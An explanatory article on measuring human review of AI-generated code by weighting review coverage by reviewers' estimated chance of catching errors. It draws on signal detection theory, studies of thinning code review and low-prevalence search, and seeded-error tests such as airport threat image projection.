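# Weighting review coverage of AI work by the probability that reviewers catch errors

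## What counting reviewed AI work leaves out

Review coverage is the share of a body of work that somebody has checked before it goes into use. Software teams have long tracked it, because many ask a second engineer to read a proposed change before it joins the shared code. It matters more now that AI systems produce work faster than people can read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Google's chief executive has described this code at Google as AI-generated and approved by engineers.

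How reassuring this is depends on what the engineers did before approving the changes. One may have read for an hour and another clicked approve within two seconds, yet both changes are recorded as reviewed. An organisation's *nominal coverage* is the share of its AI outputs recorded as reviewed, whatever the review consisted of. *Detection-weighted coverage* is the same share with each review weighted by its estimated chance of catching an error, and unreviewed outputs counted as zero.

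An *output* is a piece of AI work that a reviewer can accept or send back, such as a code change or a drafted contract clause. An *error* is a fault in an output that review is supposed to stop. Flagging a faulty output is a *hit*, letting one through is a *miss*, and flagging a sound output is a *false alarm*. No one notices a miss when it happens. Some misses surface later, when a customer complains or a system breaks, and these are called *escaped errors*. The rest stay unknown, so the count of escaped errors can never exceed the number of misses and may be far lower.

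The *detection probability* is the chance that a given review catches an error that is present. Review logs don't record it, so an organisation has to estimate it, usually from the *hit rate*, the fraction of known errors that a reviewer caught in a test.

### The one-line discount

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, people review 900 of them, and each review has a 30% chance of catching an error that is there. Nominal coverage is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. Detection-weighted coverage is

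0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27, or 27%.

If 100 of the 1,000 outputs are faulty and they are spread evenly, 90 are among the reviewed outputs and 10 among the rest. Reviewers catch 30% of the 90, which is 27, or 27% of all the faulty outputs. Of the 73 that get through, 63 were approved by a reviewer and 10 were never reviewed. A manager who saw only the 90% coverage figure would probably look for the remaining errors in the unreviewed tenth, where few of them are.

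The weighted figure doesn't depend on the number of errors. With 200 faulty outputs, the reviewers would catch 54, which is again 27%. The figure is therefore the share of errors that review can be expected to catch, provided that faulty outputs are as likely to be reviewed as sound ones. In practice, faulty outputs are often more likely to be reviewed, because a sensible team reviews its riskiest work first.

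Weighting coverage by detection probability can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a team reviews 60% of its outputs and catches half the errors in them, for a weighted coverage of 30%. Its managers then ask for 90% coverage without adding reviewers, so everybody reads faster and the detection probability drops to 30%. Nominal coverage has risen by half, but weighted coverage has fallen to 27%. These numbers are invented, but the pressure to review more without adding reviewers appears repeatedly in the studies below.

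A reviewer who flagged every output would catch every error and be useless, so a hit rate means little without a false alarm rate. Signal detection theory uses both rates to calculate two quantities, sensitivity (d′) and criterion.

### One company's review log, 2024 to 2026

The most detailed record of what happens to nominal coverage when AI greatly increases the volume of work comes from a single firm. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes submitted for review, and merging it makes the changes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's code history and logs of AI tool use, covering 802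 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Most of their paper estimates how AI affected output by comparing each developer's monthly pull requests before and after first using the tools, against colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. The review results are monthly shares for the whole organisation, which the researchers present as description, without claiming to have isolated a cause. They excluded automated accounts, which produced about 38% of all review entries and would have badly inflated any figure for human review.

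The company hit its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early 2025 level, and total pull requests rose to 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Measure in He and colleagues | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
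| Pull requests with a silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

*Silent approvals*, which are approvals with no human-written comment, stayed a steady share of all pull requests while the share that a person reviewed fell. Of the pull requests that a person reviewed, roughly 44% drew a comment at the start and 31% at the end (calculated from the table). The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. One reading is that each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the extra pull requests without it.

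Percentages also understate the growth in work that no human reviewed. If the 89% held in early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests went without human review. By April 2026, the same company was producing 310 pull requests for every 100 it had produced in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 went without human review.

How this affected detection depends on how often silent approvers catch errors, which nobody at the company measured. If a commented review catches 40% of errors and a silent one 5%, weighted coverage falls from about 18% to about 11%, a loss of two fifths, while nominal coverage falls by one quarter. If silent approvers read just as closely but had nothing to add, weighted coverage also falls by one quarter, and the disappearance of comments is no cause for alarm. The company's log fits both assumptions equally well.

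Some details support a less gloomy reading. When He and colleagues compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review, and after the mandate they drew about 9% more human comments. Late in the period, the company also adopted a policy of sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which may be a reasonable use of reviewers' limited attention if those changes were low-risk. The rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, though many kinds of damage don't lead to a revert.

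Coverage figures like those in the table can mislead if they count automated passes as reviews. The company could have counted them and reported coverage of at least 84% at the end of the period, close to the 89% that people had covered at the start. Whether an AI reviewer deserves credit depends on its probability of catching errors, which needs to be measured as it would be for any other reviewer.

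### Stable coverage, thinner review

A single firm with unlimited AI budgets and a public target may be unusual. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source GitHub repositories from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had filed a formal review within eight weeks.

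Review coverage of pull requests with no detectable AI involvement barely changed, from 78.0% in March 2024 to 78.8% in June 2026. Coverage was lower for pull requests with traces of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted repositories by their number of active contributors, so it may reflect which projects use AI heavily more than how reviewers treat AI code. The detection method also gives only a lower bound on AI use, since plenty of AI-written code carries no label.

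The clear drop came from 42 accounts that each merged 300 or more pull requests in some quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. They defined these accounts by volume alone and drew no inference about the accounts' AI use. Human review coverage of these accounts' work was near 50% in early 2024, fell below 30%, and was 19.8% in June 2026. The decline was milder on a constant set of active repositories, to a quarterly median of about 40%. The accounts' share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7% to 15.2%, enough to lower total coverage. Adding up the monthly counts for all groups gives coverage of about 77% in March 2024 and 68% in June 2026, with most of the difference due to the fleet accounts.

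Comment rates changed much more than coverage did. Among pull requests that got a human review, reviewers in early 2024 left 3.96 inline comments per thousand lines changed. By June 2026, the rate was 1.82 for pull requests without detected AI use (46% of the early 2024 level) and 1.44 for those with it (36%). Nominal coverage for ordinary contributors stayed flat over the same period.

The size of that decline depends on whether comments are counted per line or per pull request. Pull requests got longer, and the line counts include machine-generated files and copied-in libraries that reviewers wouldn't normally read. Recomputed from the same monthly totals, comments per reviewed pull request (without detected AI use) fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 in March 2024 to about 1.10 in June 2026, while comments per line fell by more than half. The per-line rate is more relevant if errors grow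 in proportion to lines, but it exaggerates the decline if the added lines are mostly boilerplate.

Nominal coverage of AI work has risen in other open-source data. In a separate sample of public projects, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that more than half of merged agent-written pull requests received no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards the roughly 14% that is normal for human-written ones. They warn against relying on such trends, including their own, because the results depend heavily on who counts as a reviewer. In their sample, the developer who had assigned the work to the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent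 reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author checking their own work. Readers cannot interpret an organisation's reviewed share unless it states which rule it uses, regardless of how likely its reviewers are to catch errors.

### What reviewers report, and what a comment is worth

Logs record what reviewers did on screen, but the nearest evidence of how closely they read is what they say themselves. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a later survey of its staff, which received 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026. Different respondents saw different questions, so the survey's percentages are based on smaller groups.

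Of those asked, 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Among respondents who could compare with the period before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% less often. Pressure to review faster affected 41% at least half the time. One interviewee said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review".

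These are self-reports from one company, with a response rate of 9%, and people who feel overloaded may be more likely to answer. The sampling creates a bias in the opposite direction, because the researchers invited only staff who had posted a comment on the company's code platform in the previous six weeks, which excluded anyone who had only clicked approve. In a separate set of questions, 78% of respondents thought that using AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.

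The survey gives reasons to doubt that a written comment proves a reviewer paid attention, or that silence proves they didn't. Asked how they had adapted their reviewing, 38% of respondents said they had become more selective about what they commented on and let minor points go. A reviewer like that may read every line and write nothing. Of those asked about their AI use, 23% had tools that generate comments and post them automatically, with no human editing. He and colleagues filtered out known bots and templated text, but a fluent AI-written comment posted under an employee's own name could pass such a filter. Nobody knows how common such comments were at the company they studied.

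Some of the change in comments may also reflect a change in what reviewers look for. In the same survey, 71% agreed and 14% disagreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. A reviewer who asks one question about whether a change should exist at all may do more good than one who leaves six remarks on variable names, but counting comments would rank the second reviewer higher.

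Even a perfect measure of reviewers' attention would not show how well they catch errors. Agarwal and colleagues built a causal model from 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. It separates review depth, the attention a reviewer applies, from review effectiveness, which covers how well the review finds problems. In the model, AI-written code whose purpose nobody can reconstruct lowers effectiveness even when the reviewer makes a full effort, because there is nothing to check the code against. Agarwal and colleagues drew this theory from practitioners' opinions and have not tested it, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would affect reviews with comments as much as those without.

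None of the four studies measured error detection, and Bodkin and colleagues say that healthy review metrics do not prove understanding and that falling ones do not disprove it. Estimating a detection probability requires knowing which outputs contained errors and which of those the reviewer flagged, but a review log records only the flags.

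## Describing a reviewer by hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no decisions from uncertain evidence. Psychologists first applied it to perception, such as whether a listener could hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses in medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and factory inspection. A reviewer of AI work makes the same kind of decision. Each output either contains an error or doesn't, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it through.

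### Two distributions and a criterion

A reviewer reading an output may get a stronger or weaker sense that something is wrong with it. The theory treats this sense as a single quantity, the strength of the evidence for an error. Sound outputs usually produce weak evidence, though an unfamiliar coding style can make a good change look suspicious. Faulty outputs usually produce stronger evidence, though some errors look natural. A plot of how often each strength occurs has two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the curve for faulty outputs to the right of the curve for sound ones.

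Because of the overlap, no reviewer can separate the two groups perfectly. The best a reviewer can do is pick a point on the scale and flag everything above it, and that point is the criterion. It divides each curve in two, which gives four outcomes:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Faulty output** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound output** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

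The hit rate is the share of the faulty curve above the criterion, and the false alarm rate is the share of the sound curve above it. Stanislaw and Todorov draw two curves of equal width with peaks two standard deviations apart. With the criterion half a standard deviation above the peak of the sound curve, the hit rate is 93% and the false alarm rate is 31%. Both rates fall as the criterion moves right and rise as it moves left. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, a reviewer has to move the curves apart, perhaps by learning the codebase or checking the output against its specification.

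### Calculating d′ and c

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the point where the reviewer starts flagging. Both come from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1.64 for 5%, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards flagging. Some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of its sign.

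Take a reviewer who catches 60% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Then z(0.60) = 0.25 and z(0.05) = −1.64, so

d′ = 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.90 and c = −(0.25 − 1.64) / 2 ≈ 0.70.

If the reviewer becomes more reluctant to flag work, so that c rises to 1.2 while d′ stays the same, then z(H) = d′/2 − c = −0.25 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −2.15. The hit rate is about 40% and the false alarm rate about 1.6%. The reviewer distinguishes good work from bad as well as before but catches a third fewer errors. If the team reviews 90% of its outputs, its detection-weighted coverage drops from 54% to 36%.

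Changes in sensitivity and changes in criterion need different remedies, so a team should know which has occurred. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, so measures to restore sensitivity would address the wrong problem. In the 1940s, radiologists found that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because their criteria differed. They were later instructed to go through all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the ones they had flagged with a high one. A team reviewing AI work could do the same if it had time for a second look.

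### Why a hit rate needs a false alarm rate

If a test contains only faulty outputs, a reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect score, and nobody finds out that the false alarm rate is also 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one of the two kinds of item. A test of reviewers therefore needs to mix sound outputs with faulty ones.

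Scoring the percentage of correct answers doesn't solve the problem either. Wixted compares two people in a memory test, which has the same structure as an error-detection test. The first has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%, and the second has rates of 98% and 50%. When the two kinds of item are equally common, the first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%. Yet d′ is about 2 for both, and the second scores lower because they say yes more readily.

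The two would create very different workloads as reviewers. Among 1,000 outputs of which 100 are faulty, the first would flag 84 faulty outputs and 144 sound ones, while the second would flag 98 faulty outputs and 450 sound ones. The second workload might be acceptable for software in a medical device, where a missed error could injure someone, but most other teams could not keep up with it.

Weighted coverage still uses the hit rate as its detection probability, because the number of errors caught depends on the criterion as well as on d′. The false alarm rate helps show whether a reviewer could sustain that hit rate in ordinary work. A reviewer who catches 98% of errors but also sends back half of all sound outputs will probably flag fewer outputs once colleagues complain.

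### What the formulas assume

The formula for d′ fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. This will happen often in tests of reviewers, since a careful reviewer may raise no false alarms. The most common repair is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of sound outputs in the test. Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and no false alarms. With 20 sound outputs, the substitute rate is 2.5% and d′ is 2.21. With 200, the substitute rate is 0.25% and d′ is 3.06. Much of that difference comes from the size of the test, so a d′ calculated this way should always be reported with the number of outputs used to calculate it.

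Averaging hit and false alarm rates across reviewers can also distort d′. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2, but one flags readily (c = −1) and the other reluctantly (c = 1). Their hit rates are 98% and 50%, and their false alarm rates are 50% and 2%. The averages are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of 1.28. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling data only from people with similar sensitivity and criteria.

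The formulas also assume that the two curves are normal and equally wide. This is doubtful for review, because errors range from glaring to nearly invisible, so the faulty curve may well be wider. Suppose it is one and a half times as wide. If a reviewer with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5% became more reluctant to flag work, until the false alarm rate fell to 1.6%, the hit rate would be about 47%, not the 40% the formulas predict. The calculated d′ would rise from 1.90 to about 2.07 even though the reviewer's ability had not changed. A test that asks reviewers how sure they are, say on a six-point scale, can reveal such a difference in width, which a test that records only flags can't.

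### Why the criterion rises when errors are rare

Error prevalence, the share of outputs that contain an error, does not appear in the formulas for d′ and c, but it does affect how often a reviewer's flags are correct. Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the reviewer raises 60 correct flags and 45 false ones. If only 10 are faulty, the reviewer raises 6 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Nearly nine in ten flags are then wrong, which gives the reviewer good reason to demand more evidence before flagging another output.

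The theory gives the criterion that would minimise the total cost of mistakes. Let p be the error prevalence and k the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. At a distance c from the midpoint, the faulty curve is e^(d′c) times as high as the sound curve. Flagging pays when p × k × (height of the faulty curve) exceeds (1 − p) × (height of the sound curve), so the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / (p × k)] / d′.

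For the reviewer with a d′ of 1.90, this gives:

| Error prevalence | Best c if a miss costs the same as a false alarm | Hit rate | Best c if a miss costs 20 times as much | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 83% | −1.58 | 99% |
| 10% | 1.16 | 42% | −0.42 | 91% |
| 1% | 2.42 | 7% | 0.84 | 54% |

A reviewer who catches very few rare errors is therefore not necessarily lazy or incompetent. If misses and false alarms are equally bad for the reviewer, raising c from 0.70 to 1.2 is about the right response when prevalence falls from 21% to 9%. In practice, a false alarm may be worse for the reviewer than a miss, because an annoyed colleague responds at once and a miss may never come to light.

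The formula also shows how weighted coverage could fall while an AI system improves. In the equal-cost column, cutting the prevalence of errors from 10% to 1% lowers the hit rate from 42% to 7%, but it also lowers the number of missed errors per 1,000 outputs from 58 to about 9.

### Experiments with rare targets

The best evidence that people behave roughly like this comes from visual search experiments. Participants typically look at a series of displays, such as simulated X-rays of luggage, and decide whether each one contains a target. The experimenters vary how many displays contain a target and keep the task otherwise the same.

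Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner ran the founding study, which *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes as an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other laboratories have since found the same effect in searches for letters, road hazards and signs of cancer in mammograms. According to earlier work summarized in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or lower.

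Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of trials contained a target with one in which 1% to 30% did, mostly 2% to 5%. The criterion was higher in the low-prevalence condition by 1.80 standard deviations of participants' scores (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity differed by 0.13, with an interval that included zero. The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and they found no reliable difference between novices and professional radiologists or security officers.

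The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Caruso and colleagues found that small studies tended to report larger effects, a pattern that can arise when journals publish striking results more readily. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. Their range of plausible results for a future study runs from 0.10 to 3.50, so the direction of the shift is fairly certain but its size is very uncertain.

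The shift was about one standard deviation larger in studies that told participants after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the effect shrinks and sometimes disappears. In some tasks where people sort items into categories one at a time, it reverses, and people count more and more borderline items as belonging to the rare category.

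Attempts to remove the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped. It also increased false alarms, as expected if the bursts lowered the criterion without improving sensitivity.

A high criterion may not be the whole explanation. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that searchers also have a quitting threshold, which determines how long they look before answering that nothing is there. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* summarises eye-tracking research that supports this, because in many misses the searcher never looked at the target. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in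 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. Giving up early lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, so it can look like a higher criterion in the calculation. But becoming more willing to flag errors won't help a reviewer catch a faulty line they never reached.

### Rare errors in code and prose

If the effect carries over to AI work, a test in which half the outputs contain seeded errors (known errors planted on purpose) would overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work. With the founding study's figures, reviewers' hit rate would be 93% in the test and 70% in ordinary work. A team that reviews 90% of its outputs would then calculate a weighted coverage of 84% from the test, when the figure for its ordinary work would be 63%.

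A team could correct for part of this if it knew its false alarm rate in ordinary work, which is easier to estimate than the hit rate because most outputs are sound and authors usually dispute mistaken flags. It could then use d′ from the test to calculate the working hit rate from z(H) = d′ + z(F). With a d′ of 1.90, a working false alarm rate of 2% implies a hit rate of 44%, and a rate of 1% implies 33%. The estimate is sensitive to small errors in F, and it assumes that reviewers tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well in daily work as they did in the test.

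Nobody has established that the effect carries over to reviewing code or prose. The studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled used only medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters. Participants in such studies usually know what they are looking for, and the target is somewhere on the screen. An error in code may be a missing check, which a reviewer can find only by working out what the code should do. A search trial also typically lasts seconds, while reading a long change can take an hour and involve many separate judgements.

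One visual-search result suggests that reviewers could do worse than the simplest experiments imply. In *How did I miss that?*, observers looked for specific objects and for anything from a broad category at the same time. When targets from the broad category were rare, observers missed 37.5% of them and only 5% of the specific objects. Even when both kinds were equally common, the error rates were 23% for the broad category and 9% for the specific objects. A reviewer looking for anything wrong with a change is also searching for a very broad category, and the errors that matter most are probably rare within it.

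Feedback could strengthen or weaken the prevalence effect. Code reviewers seldom learn at once whether an approval was correct, and visual-search studies without trial-by-trial feedback found weaker effects. But reviewers hear about false alarms from the author within hours and about misses much later, if ever. Reviewers who rarely meet real errors may also begin to flag trivial ones, as people did in the sorting tasks. An organisation could only find out how its own reviewers behave by testing them at more than one error prevalence.

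### Oversight of AI as signal detection

Most of this theory predates current AI systems. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to the people who supervise them. They argue that reliable error detection is crucial to effective oversight, and that research should separate overseers' sensitivity from their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. They discuss features of the task, the system and the person that could affect either, and count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors.

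A hit rate depends on agreeing which outputs are faulty. People disagree about fairness, so when Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfairness, they say that a researcher must first choose a standard. Reviews of code and contracts have the same problem whenever an output works but is badly designed or ambiguous. Two organisations with equally good reviewers could report different detection probabilities if only one counts poor design as an error.

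Detection is also only part of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat it as one of three forms of effective oversight, alongside taking over when a system fails and combining human and AI judgement so that the pair outperforms either alone. They add that detecting errors helps only if the overseer has an effective way to intervene. A reviewer may score well in a test but prevent few errors if the author can dismiss their flags with a click.

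Benk and Miller (2026) show in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that the way AI advice is presented can change a person's criterion. They asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without help, so they said yes on less evidence. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but were no better protected against this shift.

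A hit in this experiment was finding a theme, not catching the AI in a mistake. Each participant also made only ten judgements in each of the experiment's two phases, so the estimate of any one person's rates is crude. The result is still a reason to test reviewers with the interface they use at work. If a coding tool displays "no issues found" beside a change, a reviewer may well need stronger evidence before flagging it.

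### Several errors in one output

Signal detection theory in this form assumes one yes-or-no answer for each output. But a long code change can contain several errors, and a reviewer may miss them all and flag something that is correct. If reviews are scored by output, that review counts as a hit.

Suppose 100 faulty outputs contain a total of 150 errors, and a reviewer flags 60 of the outputs. In 45 of those, the reviewer's comment identifies one real error, and in the other 15 it points to a correct line. The hit rate is 60% by output but only 30% by error, because the reviewer found 45 of the 150 errors. At 90% nominal coverage, weighted coverage is 54% using the hit rate by output and 27% using the hit rate by error.

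Which rate to use depends on what happens after a flag. If the team discards the whole output and has the AI system start again, a flag with a mistaken reason still keeps the faulty version out, although the replacement may have errors too. If the author repairs only what the comment mentions, the other 105 errors go into use, so 30% is the relevant rate.

Imaging researchers developed free-response analysis for this situation, because a scan can contain several tumours and a radiologist can mark any number of places on it. It replaces the hit rate with the share of tumours the radiologist locates, and the false alarm rate with the average number of false marks per scan. That average can exceed one, so the formulas for d′ and c don't apply. Analysts instead compare radiologists by plotting one measure against the other as each radiologist's willingness to mark varies.

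To use this method for code or text, a team would need a rule for when a comment counts as locating an error. If a function returns the wrong value and the reviewer comments on the line that calls it, one scorer might count a hit and another a miss.

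## Planting known errors to measure a reviewer

In a seeded-error test, an organisation plants errors in some outputs, sends them through its ordinary review and counts how many the reviewers flag.

In the early 1970s, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed planting bugs in a program to estimate how many others remained. Suppose a team plants 20 bugs, and its testers find 12 of them along with 30 natural bugs. If the testers find natural bugs as readily as planted ones, those 30 are 60% of the natural bugs, so the program had 50 natural bugs and 20 remain. Critics usually question the assumption that both kinds are equally easy to find. If the testers caught 60% of planted bugs but only 30% of natural ones, the program had 100 natural bugs and 70 remain. A test of reviewers depends on the same assumption, and most of the work of designing one goes into making the planted errors as hard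 to find as real ones.

### Choosing the errors

The organisers start by listing the classes of error they want reviewers to catch, and how serious each would be if it went into use. Hit rates can differ so much between classes that an average is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of errors. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three experiments on AI reviewers, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. Some bugs were textbook boundary mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step early. Others broke a convention that can't be inferred from the code alone, such as how to divide an insurance premium over a year. The AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model and on how much outside knowledge the bug required.

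Human reviewers' catch rates probably vary by type of error too. If reviewers catch 90% of boundary mistakes and 20% of broken conventions, a test split evenly between the two gives a hit rate of 55%. If only a fifth of real errors are boundary mistakes and the rest are broken conventions, the real hit rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. The organisers can correct for this by weighting each type by its share of real errors, but they know those shares only from errors that somebody found, which leaves out the ones that are hardest to find. Published counts can suggest which types to start with. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that earlier studies most often reported functional and stability bugs.

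Some classes of error tend to get left out because they are hard to plant. Omissions, for example, are harder to plant than altered lines. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes, points out that omissions may be particularly difficult for clinicians to identify, because they have to recognise that something is absent. A test for code reviewers should therefore include missing checks as well as wrong ones.

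A team needs to measure a separate hit rate for each level of severity. If it plants 18 cosmetic errors and two that would destroy customer data, it could report a hit rate of 90% even though its reviewers missed both of the dangerous ones.

### Three sources of seeds

Errors that have already got past an organisation's own reviewers make realistic seeds. They are harder to catch than the average error, so the hit rate on them probably understates the hit rate on errors in general. Colleagues may also remember the incident, so someone should rebuild the mistake in a different part of the product before using it.

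Small mutations, such as a reversed comparison or a changed number, are easy to produce by the hundred. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) injected bugs into AI-written code given to 917 students, and most of the bugs were small, local changes that resembled plausible near-misses. To count distinct bugs, the researchers ignored comments and formatting and merged versions that differed only in variable names. A team should do the same, because 50 renamed copies of one mistake are closer to one planted error than to 50. Mutations also tend to sit on a single line, whereas a real error may come from two parts of a change that are each fine alone.

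AI-written mistakes are the third source. The team gives an AI system tasks that the team already has thorough tests for, and keeps the outputs that fail. These errors arise in the same way as the ones reviewers face, but tests can detect all of them, and in ordinary work tests would have stopped many of them before a person saw them. The team could partly correct for this by using tests that its normal pipeline doesn't run.

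Whatever the source, the organisers have to check for errors they did not plant, since an output they count as sound may contain some. The student study recorded natural bugs separately from injected ones because AI-written code contains both.

### Seeds that look like seeds

Airports have run a large version of this test for years. X-ray machines at many checkpoints use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted it, and each screener's results add up to a hit rate. Many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

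In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) checked whether the projected threats look real. They sampled 600 images containing projected threats from 14 machines at one European airport, half in winter and half in summer, and had 51 professional screeners rate them, with at least 12 screeners per image. The screeners judged 24% of the images to have a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, and 26% to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The rate was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

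The airport's average hit rate was 88%, and Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overestimates detection of real threats. Those flawed images can account for at most six points of the overestimate. Even if screeners caught every image in the unrealistic 34%, they would have caught about 82% of the rest, because (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 ≈ 0.82. This limit covers only the flaws that screeners could see and name. Real threats may also be harder to find than even the realistic images, and since screeners rarely see a real bomb, they may not know what one should look like.

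To reduce the problem, Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats onto bags, especially cluttered ones, while keeping some in trays so that screeners don't stop looking there. They also describe systems that combine the threat and the bag in advance, so that staff can check each image before it is used. A software team could do something similar by asking an experienced engineer to tell seeds from past real errors, then dropping any seeds the engineer can reliably identify. This works for the kinds of error the team has already seen, but it can't show whether the seeds resemble errors that nobody has found.

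The organisers can also measure each seed's difficulty by its miss rate across many reviewers. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, does something similar. According to the Government Accountability Office's audit *Aviation Security* (2016), TSA may replace test images that nearly everyone spots and reassess those that many miss. This keeps the test useful for training, but changing the seeds can make the hit rate rise or fall even when the reviewers are no better or worse. Using a fixed set of seeds in every round would make the rounds comparable, but reviewers might learn the set.

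### Hiding the seeds in the queue

An output with a planted error should reach reviewers through the normal queue, with the same assignment rules, labels and descriptions as other outputs. Clues such as an account with no history, or a change that isn't part of any current project, can reveal that the error was planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked nine screeners whether a noise or a delay had ever revealed that a threat was projected, and all nine said no.

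Tests run by colleagues are harder to keep secret. Besides projecting images, TSA sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. Airport staff normally organised these tests locally, but in fiscal year 2015 TSA hired a contractor to run the same tests at 40 airports. GAO reported that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The gap shrank over the following six months, which officials attributed to better communication with the airports about their testing. The size of the gap isn't public because the results are classified. GAO staff observed 26 covert tests for a 2019 report, also titled *Aviation Security*. One of the report's nine recommendations, as listed by HSToday, was that TSA should assess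 what affects the covertness and consistency of the tests that airport officials run.

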